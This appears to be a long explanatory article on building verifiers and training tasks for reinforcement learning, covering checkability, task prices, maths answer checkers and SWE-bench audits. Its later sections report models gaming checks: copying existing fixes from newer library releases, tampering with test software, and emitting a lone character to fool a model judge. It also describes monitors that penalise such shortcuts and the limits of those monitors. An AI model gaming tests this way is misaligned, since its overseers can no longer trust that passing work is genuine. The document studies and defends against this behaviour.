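A developer can do most of the assessment with a few dozen sample tasks, some expert time and an existing model.

1. Write down what the task produces and who it is for. The same words can describe very different work. A statistical assistant who prepares reports mostly formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer has to weigh qualitative evidence.
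2. Have two experts grade the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. Their rate of agreement is a realistic target for a verifier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this standard for a verifier that judges whether a model has completed a task on a computer. The new verifier agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and it had almost no false accepts, against at least 45% and 22% for two older verifiers.
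3. Time an expert doing the task and then checking someone else's attempt. If checking takes nearly as long, look for an answer key, a set of tests or a list of facts that would shorten it.
4. Have the current model attempt each task many times, and have the experts grade the results. This gives the true pass rate and shows whether the failures differ in quality.
5. Run a draft verifier on those graded attempts. Count false accepts and false rejects separately, and separately for each type of answer, because *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found errors concentrated in particular categories that an overall rate hides.
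6. Try to fool the verifier with empty answers, stock phrases and answers that only look finished. Some model judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon, according to Gupta and Joshi.

Step 5 can also be done without experts. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrites correct answers and checks how the verifier responds. The verifier has made an error if it rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as 1/2 for 0.5, or accepts one that changes it. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends running the untrained model's attempts through the verifier before training. In its test on models that act for users in areas such as travel and banking, 71 training attempts succeeded while apparently breaking a rule. In 26 of them, the verifier had rejected a legitimate action.

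There is no agreed minimum accuracy for an automatic judge, but one study in Gupta and Joshi's review gives a rough guide. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. A judge's measured accuracy can also go out of date as the model it checks improves. In another study, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong attempts but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot.

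### A ready-made index of occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, assessed the whole US economy in a similar way. They gave a language model 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. The tasks that need a physical body, about 44%, scored zero. The model rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how a grader could verify the result, how easily software could simulate the setting, how often feedback arrives, and whether the work leaves an inspectable product. The index is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

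Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Writers, physicists and chief executives scored low compared with older measures of how much AI can help in a job. Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, which shows the ratings are consistent, but models with similar training could share the same misjudgements.

The index's weak point is that it averages its ratings. A task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, well above data entry keyers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by saying that a task with perfect verification and no simulation is no more suitable than one with perfect simulation and no verification. That seems a better argument for using the lowest rating than for using the average. Mental health counsellors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, although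 the paper uses the outcome of psychotherapy as its example of a result that is hard to verify. The median is low because much of the economy is physical work. The index is useful for making a shortlist if the reader also checks each task's lowest rating.

### When the attempts are too poor to grade

Step 4 can mislead if the model is too weak. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code to reproduce an experiment from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the experiment, a small neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels of an image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Once six pixels are visible, the network picks the winner. The players choose their pixels with a search program that tries many possible continuations.

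The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. When attempts were graded only as right or wrong, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3's code was close to nonsense, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. GPT-4.1 and o3 got most of it right but made small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two players cooperate instead of compete. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely succeeded.

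The researcher argues that in 2023 this work would have looked impossible to train on with automatic checks, because the attempts were too poor for a check to distinguish much between them. The same 14 requirements became informative once models could produce partial solutions. The noise calculation supports this, since a verifier that gives most of its rewards to wrong attempts at a 1% pass rate becomes reliable at 50% without being changed.

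The experiment covers one task with three attempts per model, and nobody trained a model on the 14 requirements. The task always had a checkable answer, because the original paper describes what a correct program does. A choice of research direction has no such description, so the experiment gives little reason to think that better models would make that choice checkable. It does support repeating an assessment when a better model comes out and scoring partial progress in the meantime.

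### Is verifier's law a law?

Part of Wei's claim is close to true by definition. He says that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. If "training" means reinforcement learning with a verifier, then a task without a verifier can't supply the training signal. His prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify is also hard to refute, because anyone can say that a task AI has failed to solve is unsolvable or hasn't been solved yet.

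The claim that checkability predicts how fast AI improves across fields is empirical, so it could turn out false. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties on his list. But he also says that benchmarks without those properties would struggle to become popular, so his evidence has no comparison group.

He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has found new mathematical results by proposing many candidate programs and keeping those that score best. It solves problems like finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. AlphaEvolve searches for a single answer to each problem, so it shows that a good check helps a system find solutions, but not that the check makes a model easier to train.

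Alperen Keles argued that verifiability is the limit on what AI can learn, then offered a counterexample. Finding the prime factors of a large number is very hard and checking them takes one multiplication, yet he doesn't expect language models to get good at factoring as they can at chess. A wrong guess at a factor gives almost no information about how to make a better one, whereas a chess player can learn from partly good moves. He therefore changed the limit to "verifiable progress". This resembles Wei's graded reward, which would make that property more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

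Two equally checkable tasks can differ greatly in how easy they are to train on if one is less familiar. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats checkability and novelty as separate dimensions in a simplified model of people working with AI. Routine bug fixes are familiar and checkable, while standard reports are familiar but need a human reader. A new algorithm with a test suite is unfamiliar but checkable, and frontier research and product strategy are neither familiar nor checkable. Liang points out that being able to check an answer doesn't reveal the correct one. In training, the verifier has nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct attempt.

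The most direct test is to change only the check within a single field. The experiments of this kind in Gupta and Joshi's review don't show ease of training rising in proportion to the quality of the check. One team replaced a standard mathematics checker with a far more accurate one and gained only 0.8 points. Another gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and its score on a common test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on a newer test and with other model families, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Both experiments were in mathematics, where checks were already good, so they provide little evidence about the effect of giving a field its first reliable check.

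Even a strong match between checkability and progress across fields could have other explanations. AI companies choose which fields to pay for, and they may have chosen mathematics and code for other reasons. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. Whether they do is one of the two open questions in AI policy researcher Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. A fair test would rate many kinds of work for checkability first and then measure progress on all of them, including those without popular benchmarks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index could provide the checkability ratings, and the two researchers list comparing it with actual automation as a next step.

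## What training tasks cost and which fields labs pay for

Even when a machine could score the work, someone has to pay to turn it into training tasks. AI labs buy many of their tasks from specialist suppliers. Neither side publishes prices, so the figures come from interviews, leaks and suppliers' claims.

### What one task costs

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

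Most of the price of a training task pays for experts' time. Mercor recruits professionals to write these tasks, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained its pricing in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. A task that takes ten hours of work at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. At that rate, $200 pays for 80 minutes of work.

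Checkability affects price partly through the amount of material a task needs. A contest mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. For a Mercor legal task, lawyers outline the emails and files of a realistic case, then write the criteria for a good answer. Foody gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task and said Mercor's prices range from $50 to $10,000. Tasks set inside office software also need a replica of that software, which can cost $300,000 for a program as complex as Slack.

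Exclusivity can raise a task's price without making the task better. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much to be the only buyer, so a $500 task can become a $2,000 task. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that an exclusive contract stops other labs from buying the same product. Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as American ones because those products are known to work.

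Chinese buyers appear to pay similar amounts. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a trade report from November, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for some records of users' actions and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. These records still need a verifier before they can be used for reinforcement learning, so the products aren't quite the same.

### A budget for 1,000 tasks

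The lab also pays for the computing that each task uses in training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks. They valued computing at what a lab could earn by selling it, $15 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes), which was then the price of xAI's Grok 4. They expected attempts to grow to about 500,000 tokens within a year and assumed 64 attempts at each task. One training run would then cost

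500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

Labs use a task in several runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

The figure of 64 attempts is doubtful. Erdil and colleagues take it from DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek-AI reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. With 16, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. Foody's figures fall between those two amounts, as Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing to train an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks, or roughly $280 per task.

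The table uses the $2,400 estimate to compare 1,000 cheap tasks with 1,000 expensive ones.

| | Tasks at $500 | Tasks at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 1,000 tasks | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Computing | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $2.9 million | $4.4 million |
| Cost per task if all are sound | $2,900 | $4,400 |
| Cost per useful task if a quarter are faulty | $3,867 | $5,867 |
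| The same, if the lab removes the faulty tasks before training | $3,067 | $5,067 |

Quadrupling the price of a task raises the total cost, including computing, by only 52%. The expensive task is therefore worth buying if the model learns just over one and a half times as much from it, rather than the four times a lab would want if it looked only at the purchase price. If computing cost $600 per task, the model would have to learn about 2.4 times as much, so the case for expensive tasks depends heavily on the estimate of computing costs.

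If a quarter of the tasks are faulty, the cost per useful task rises by a third at either price. The 250 faulty tasks waste $600,000 of computing, nearly five times what the lab paid for them at $500 each. If inspection caught every fault, a lab could spend up to $600 inspecting each task and still break even.

Faults alone don't justify the higher price, though. If a quarter of the cheap tasks are faulty and all the expensive ones are sound, each useful task costs $3,867 from the cheap batch and $4,400 from the expensive one. The cheap batch remains the better buy until about 34% of it is faulty. This calculation treats faulty tasks as merely useless, but a verifier that a model can learn to fool also does harm, which makes cheap tasks a worse bargain than the table shows.

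### Did labs move to fewer, costlier tasks?

Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and computing are complementary, so a lab that spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of its money. In August 2025, they estimated computing at about $500 per task and thought it inefficient to pay much less than that for the task itself. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and choose quality over quantity. They also expected labs to shift from machine-generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time specialists who would spend months building knowledge of a field. Mechanize stood to gain if labs believed these claims.

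The prediction about price has partly come true. Foody's figure of $2,000 for a legal task is at the top of the range that Barber and Denain heard a few months earlier, and he said some tasks take a person up to a month. But Mercor still sells some tasks for $50.

Labs don't seem to be buying fewer tasks. Foody said that certain leading labs might buy 50,000 a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, a single lab would pay $600 million over six months. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), relaying a report by The Information based on a financial document, reports that Mercor's revenue from all its customers was $614 million in the first half of 2026. Mercor has several large customers, so either most tasks cost much less than $2,000 or no lab buys at that rate for long.

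Machine-built tasks are also still used, at least in software. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). Foody says people still have to write most tasks outside code, because a model can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. He suggests it might get half of the criteria right. He also says the move from cheap crowd labour to highly skilled experts was under way by 2024, before Mechanize's forecast.

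Labs therefore appear to be buying both better tasks and more of them, which makes quality control harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do the writing. Mercor checks a task by having a model attempt it ten times, scoring the attempts, and reviewing whether the scores match the task's goals.

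硅星人Pro reports that Chinese labs have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, which compare training with and without a particular component. It also reports that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. Ablations could also settle the argument over price by showing whether a model learns one and a half times as much from a $2,000 task as from a $500 one.

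### How much labs spend, and on what

Total spending on training tasks is hard to estimate. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models attempt tasks (a simulated office program, for example). Barber and Denain note that even this would be a small fraction of what labs spend on computing, citing a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

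The suppliers' revenues are large, but they cover more than checkable tasks. About 91% of Mercor's first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, but some of it paid for people to evaluate models' answers. ChinaTalk says that American suppliers sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to Forbes and notes that it covers data labelling in general, with no separate estimate for reinforcement learning environments. Checkable tasks probably account for a growing share of revenue. An executive at Scale AI, another supplier, said that reinforcement learning went from probably less than a quarter of its training work to more than half in six months (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

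Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and code have the most tasks, but demand for the two now differs. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that coding environments were in the highest demand, and they believed labs were buying defunct start-ups just for their private code. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. These tasks are easy to make, but a founder said that skills learned on them carry over less well to other work.

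Office work was the main new area in early 2026. A founder said labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and office work is both. Kourabi and Patel saw purchases grow in biology and spending rise on photography, music and design, where a program can rarely determine whether the result is good.

According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI and Anthropic are working through fields such as finance, law, cybersecurity and science in order of economic value. It cites OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers occupations chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP.

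The order matters because entering a field is expensive. One team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 high-quality data items can make a model quite good in some specialised fields. If each item cost as much as a task in the table, the data alone would cost $5 million to $200 million. Labs also have to keep buying, because tasks lose their value as models improve. A supplier that has delivered tasks for one branch of law must move on to another to get its next order. Mercor estimates that leading labs have met only 2–5% of their data needs, but as a supplier it has an incentive to give a low figure.

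### Commercial value as an explanation for uneven gains

If labs choose fields by their value, models could be uneven partly because labs spent more on some fields than others. In 2025, Karpathy explained the unevenness mainly by verifiability, but he added this point in an April 2026 talk to start-up founders. In the edited transcript, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he attributes the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and market size dictate what labs include in reinforcement learning, and that he was still not fully satisfied with the account.

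His best example is chess. Karpathy says GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining set, though many people credited general progress. A computer could check a chess game just as easily before that decision, so checkability can't explain the timing of the improvement. Similarly, a one-line program can check a count of the letters in a word, yet models were famous for getting "strawberry" wrong until, in his words, the problem was "patched".

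Karpathy published a summary of the talk that he had a language model write, and it turns the idea into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a field that lacks any one of them should show no spike. Chess fits this poorly because it has little commercial value. The formula may also count economic value twice, because in Karpathy's post economic value works by determining which fields get labs' attention. The formula is probably more useful as a list of causes than for calculation.

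A field is equally checkable for every lab, so if only checkability mattered, models from different labs should have similar strengths. Differences between them would be evidence that labs' attention matters too. The Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz that he saw much more divergence among labs than a year earlier, with some concentrating on code and others on business customers or consumers. But he was describing the labs' priorities, and a fair test would compare their models' scores.

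Labs' attention to each field is hard to measure from outside, because they don't publish the full mix of tasks they train on. If the only sign that a lab cared about a field is that its model improved there, the claim that attention caused the improvement can't be tested. Spending by field would be an independent measure, but the available reports give only a rough ranking. It is also hard to separate the effect of attention from that of easy checking, since labs may have cared about code early partly because it was easy to check.

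Cost can explain why some checkable skills stay untrained. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that building a separate training process for every small part of a job isn't worth the cost. An AI lab can spread the $2.9 million cost of 1,000 cheap coding tasks over millions of customers, but a skill that only a few laboratories need may never earn back a fraction of that.

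Karpathy sees an opening for start-ups in valuable, checkable fields that labs have neglected, but he declined to name any. Mercor's training run gives some idea of how much a model can improve in a field with few ready-made checks. It raised GLM 4.7's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor wrote both the tasks and the benchmark, which makes such a gain easier to get, although Foody says the model also improved on GDPval.

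## Mathematics problems with answer keys and code with tests

Builders of training tasks have an advantage in mathematics and software because many problems with answers and programs with tests already exist. They mostly have to filter and repackage this material, and they can automate much of that work.

Barber and Denain point out that most mathematics problems don't require an environment, because the model uses no tools. One program can check a whole collection of them. A software task needs a working copy of a whole project, so collections of software tasks are smaller. Big-Math has 215,608 mathematics problems, about nine times as many as DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

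### Preparing mathematics problems

A builder starts with problems from textbooks, school exams and competitions, and removes those that a program can't mark. Proofs go first, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a stored one. (A program can check a proof only after someone has translated it into a formal language.)

The builder removes multiple-choice questions next, because a model can pass them by guessing. Suppose a question has four options and the model can really solve it in 5% of its attempts. If it guesses on the rest, a quarter of those guesses also pass. About 29% of attempts then earn a reward, which looks like an ideal pass rate for training, but only about one in six of those rewarded attempts reflects a real solution. If a question still makes sense without its options, the builder can delete them and keep it. Answers from a wide range are much harder to guess.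 AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds once in a thousand tries.

The builder then needs a program that checks whether the model's answer equals the stored one. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of an open reasoning model, gives a typical sequence. The program extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning, converts it to a standard form and compares the text with the stored answer. The attempt passes if the texts match. Otherwise, the program calls Math-Verify, an open-source library that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

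The program needs that last test because one answer can be written in many ways. The numbers 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are equal, x(x + 1) equals x² + x, and the set {1, 2} equals {2, 1}. If the stored answer is "5 km", the builder has to decide whether to accept "5" or "5,000 m". The Skywork team found that Math-Verify could still give wrong results on unusual formats and on problems with several answers.

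The last filter is the pass rate. The builder drops problems that the model always solves, but a pass rate of 0% may come from a faulty checker. For example, if a checker fails on every answer that contains a set, all problems with such answers will have a pass rate of 0%. A builder who drops all unsolved problems would then remove that kind of mathematics from training without noticing.

### Right answers that a checker rejects

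In *Where the Verifier Fails*, independent researcher Esther Xin applied her rewriting test to four widely used checkers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The table shows how many of the meaning-preserving rewrites each checker accepted.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Where the failures came from |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after tidying, from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Half from spaces and punctuation, a third from fractions written as decimals or the reverse |
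| Three stages: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | No verdict at all on some notations, including sets |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX (the usual typesetting code for mathematics) | 79.9% | 93% from spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 74% from spaces and punctuation |

Xin found that a full stop or a line break after a correct expression was often enough to cause a rejection. This is much easier to fix than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which earlier work had blamed for such failures. The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which disagreed on half of the answers. Two teams that both report using Math-Verify may therefore be scoring their models quite differently.

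The three-stage checker also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounded decimals but too loose for large whole numbers. It accepted every answer that was off by one if the true value was 10,000 or more, and none if it was smaller. A builder could avoid this by requiring an exact match whenever the stored answer is a whole number.

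These percentages don't estimate the error rate in training, because real attempts don't contain all the rewrites equally often. Measurements on real attempts vary a lot. Gupta and Joshi's review put the average false-reject rate of rule-based checkers at 7–14%, while Xin cites a figure near 38% from another study. *TinyV* (2025) had two language models re-mark responses and counted a false reject only when both judged the response correct. The rate varied widely by problem source and exceeded 50% in the worst, CN_K12. The main causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. Two language models can share a mistake, so the CN_K12 figure may be somewhat too high. A builder can't safely borrow a published error rate, because it depends on the checker's settings, the source of the problems and the way the model writes.

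A language model can recognise equivalent answers that a rule-based checker misses, but it can also make more errors overall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker rejected a right answer because it failed to match 0.028672 with 448/15,625. On 500 competition problems in the same experiment, the rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. One response that the model judge accepted contained only empty boxes where the answer should have been.

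Training can make a model judge's errors worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several verifiers during reinforcement learning, using GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 sampled questions as the standard. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from one small model-based verifier diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. The model being trained had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. The rule-based checker's reward did not diverge in this way.

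Many teams could combine the two by running the program first and asking a model only about the answers the program rejects. This saves computing, but the main weakness remains because nearly every wrong answer still reaches the model judge. For mathematics, it is probably better to fix the program's trivial faults first and use a model judge only for problem types where the program still fails often.

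### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Training with an answer key gives every word in a rewarded attempt the same credit, so it also reinforces any bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

Training on many problems limits the damage. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3, and because it usually gives wrong answers, training will discourage it. A shortcut that often works is harder to remove. Contest problems tend to have neat answers, so a model can do well by working out the first few cases and assuming that the pattern continues. This is a useful way to find answers, and mathematicians do it too. It becomes a problem if people want the model to explain why the answer is right, because a proof and a lucky extrapolation get the same reward.

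### Contest programs

In a programming contest, contestants read a problem statement with a few examples and submit a program. The contest's software runs the program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with stored correct ones. Because the inputs are hidden, a program can't pass by storing the expected outputs.

With the time limit, the same check also measures whether the method is efficient. Suppose the task is to find whether any two numbers in a list of 200,000 are equal. Comparing every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons, or roughly 20 seconds at a billion a second. Sorting the list first and comparing neighbours takes a few million steps, so only this method passes a two-second limit.

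Many contest problems come without their full hidden tests, so builders generate new ones. A program writes random inputs, and a solution believed to be correct supplies the expected outputs. This can produce thousands of tests with little effort, but random inputs seldom include the unusual cases that careless programs get wrong, such as an empty list or one in which every number is the same. If the solution has a bug, its wrong outputs become the expected ones. Some problems have several valid outputs, for example when two routes are equally short. For these, the builder has to write a small program that checks whether an output is valid, because comparing it with one stored output would reject other correct answers.

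### Turning a project's history into tasks

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores the current files and every earlier version. Someone who finds a bug reports it as an issue. A programmer then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and merge it if they approve. The change often includes new tests that check whether the bug is fixed. When it does, the issue and the merged pull request together provide a problem, a solution and a way of checking other solutions.

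The best-known collection of this kind is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. Some of the tests fail on that code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, explains how to produce such tasks in large numbers:

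1. A program collects pull requests that have a linked issue and splits each merged change into the fix and the tests.
2. It restores the project to its state before the fix and installs everything the project needs inside a container, a sealed software environment that runs the same way on any computer.
3. It writes a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a failure.
4. It checks the script twice. With the new tests added, the old code must fail and the fixed code must pass.
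5. If either check goes wrong, a coding agent tries to repair the script.

In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi adds eight reruns to check that the results don't change. Some tests are unreliable, for example because they depend on timing, and would reward or punish attempts at random. The reruns catch the worst of these. By simple arithmetic, a test that gives the wrong result 30% of the time gets through eight reruns only about 6% of the time, but one that does so 10% of the time gets through about 43% of the time.

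Besides pull requests, Xiaomi uses requests that its employees contribute from their daily work, and agents write the tests for them. Other agents find useful functions in existing code, describe what each one does and ask the model to write it again. This greatly enlarges the supply, because any working program can become a source of tasks even if nobody filed a bug report.

Security work offers another existing supply of checkable tasks. OSS-Fuzz, a public project that feeds random inputs to open-source software to find bugs, has tens of thousands of confirmed cases. Xiaomi asks the model to construct an input that triggers a particular bug. A complex program may have dozens of other ways to crash, so Xiaomi's verifier accepts an attempt only if the type and location of the crash match the original bug report. This check gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute.

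### Validation by people

Passing both checks in step 4 doesn't prove that a task is fair. The Qwen team found tasks with instructions only a few words long, and others that referred to private discussions the model couldn't read. One kind of faulty test treated a typo in the original program as the expected output. In these cases the old code fails the tests and the original fix passes them, so the script looks sound.

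Human reviewers can remove many of these tasks, but they end up with few usable tasks for the amount of reviewing. When OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were included in the final set. That is about ten expert reviews for each problem in the set.

The Qwen team therefore built an agent to review tasks. It explores the project, reads the tests and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. On tasks that people had labelled, the version that also saw the original fix scored 91 out of 100 at judging clarity and 81 at judging whether the tests matched, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Tasks that the training model never solved were faulty much more often than tasks it usually solved. This supports the warning from Barber and Denain's interviewees that a pass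 rate of 0% may mean a broken task. When the Qwen team trained a model on the filtered tasks, it did better on two of three software benchmarks and about the same on the third.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Even the reviewed set had many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

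The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests import a function from the original fix called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the task described only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

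The 59.4% rate applies to problems that o3 found hard, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up at least 16.4% of all 500, even if the other 362 are perfect, which is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If a model can't fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest score it can fairly reach is about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models solved tasks that an honest solver could not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't require, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. One drawback of getting tasks free from public repositories is that labs also train models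 on those repositories.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while engineers working in groups of five counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates the total at about 30%. The faults included overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, as before, but also tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found thin tests in 9.4% of tasks, more than twice as many as the agents did. Checking with agents alone may therefore miss thin tests, the fault that is most harmful in training.

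The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, and by the engineers' count, 65.9% are. At least about 8 points of the best score must therefore have come from broken tasks by the first count, and about 14 by the second. Thin tests or copying could explain some of those points. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record later changes.

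Verifiers for this kind of work therefore reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Loosening a strict test admits more correct answers but can also admit more wrong ones. Xiaomi tries to measure both kinds of error by having an agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then independently decides what a correct solution requires, judges the four attempts and compares its verdicts with the test results. If they disagree, the task needs review. This catches faults that reading the tests would miss, but the auditing agent can also be wrong.

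### Passing the tests by finding the fix

A repository task has a weakness that a mathematics problem usually lacks, which is that its solution already exists somewhere on the internet. Xiaomi found that its models exploited this in several ways. One model, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Another downloaded the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib to see how its developers had solved the problem.

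The Qwen team counted such behaviour in training attempts by an internal model. The team had already removed later versions from the repositories and turned off network access where a task didn't need it. About 60% of all attempts passed. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved the existing solution, but 72% of those passed. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41% of the time, perhaps because the protections worked or because the model tampered mostly on tasks it couldn't solve.

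The team then added a monitor that reviews everything the model did during an attempt and reduces the reward if it finds a suspicious shortcut. After each stretch of training, an agent looks through recent attempts for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without this monitor on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Average of three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
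|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. A developer who looked only at the test results would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. The improvement in the first row is impressive, but the same kind of monitor was used both to train the model and to identify clean passes. If the model learned a trick that the monitor doesn't detect, the table would count passes that used it as clean.

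Builders can also make the tests harder to tamper with. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a verifier that rebuilds the program from its source code, so the model can't leave a doctored version behind. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the reward. The reward is zero if the build fails, the tests take too long, or fewer tests run than the task declares. Without that last rule, a model could avoid failing a test by preventing it from running.

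Before training, Xiaomi had an agent attack each environment. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi's engineers hadn't thought of, and it found more after each round of repairs. Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could no longer exploit any environment. It kept auditing during training because the model may find exploits that the agent missed.

### Test-passing code that maintainers would refuse

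Code that passes fair tests without gaming them may still not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they could accept it or ask for revisions, as in their ordinary work.

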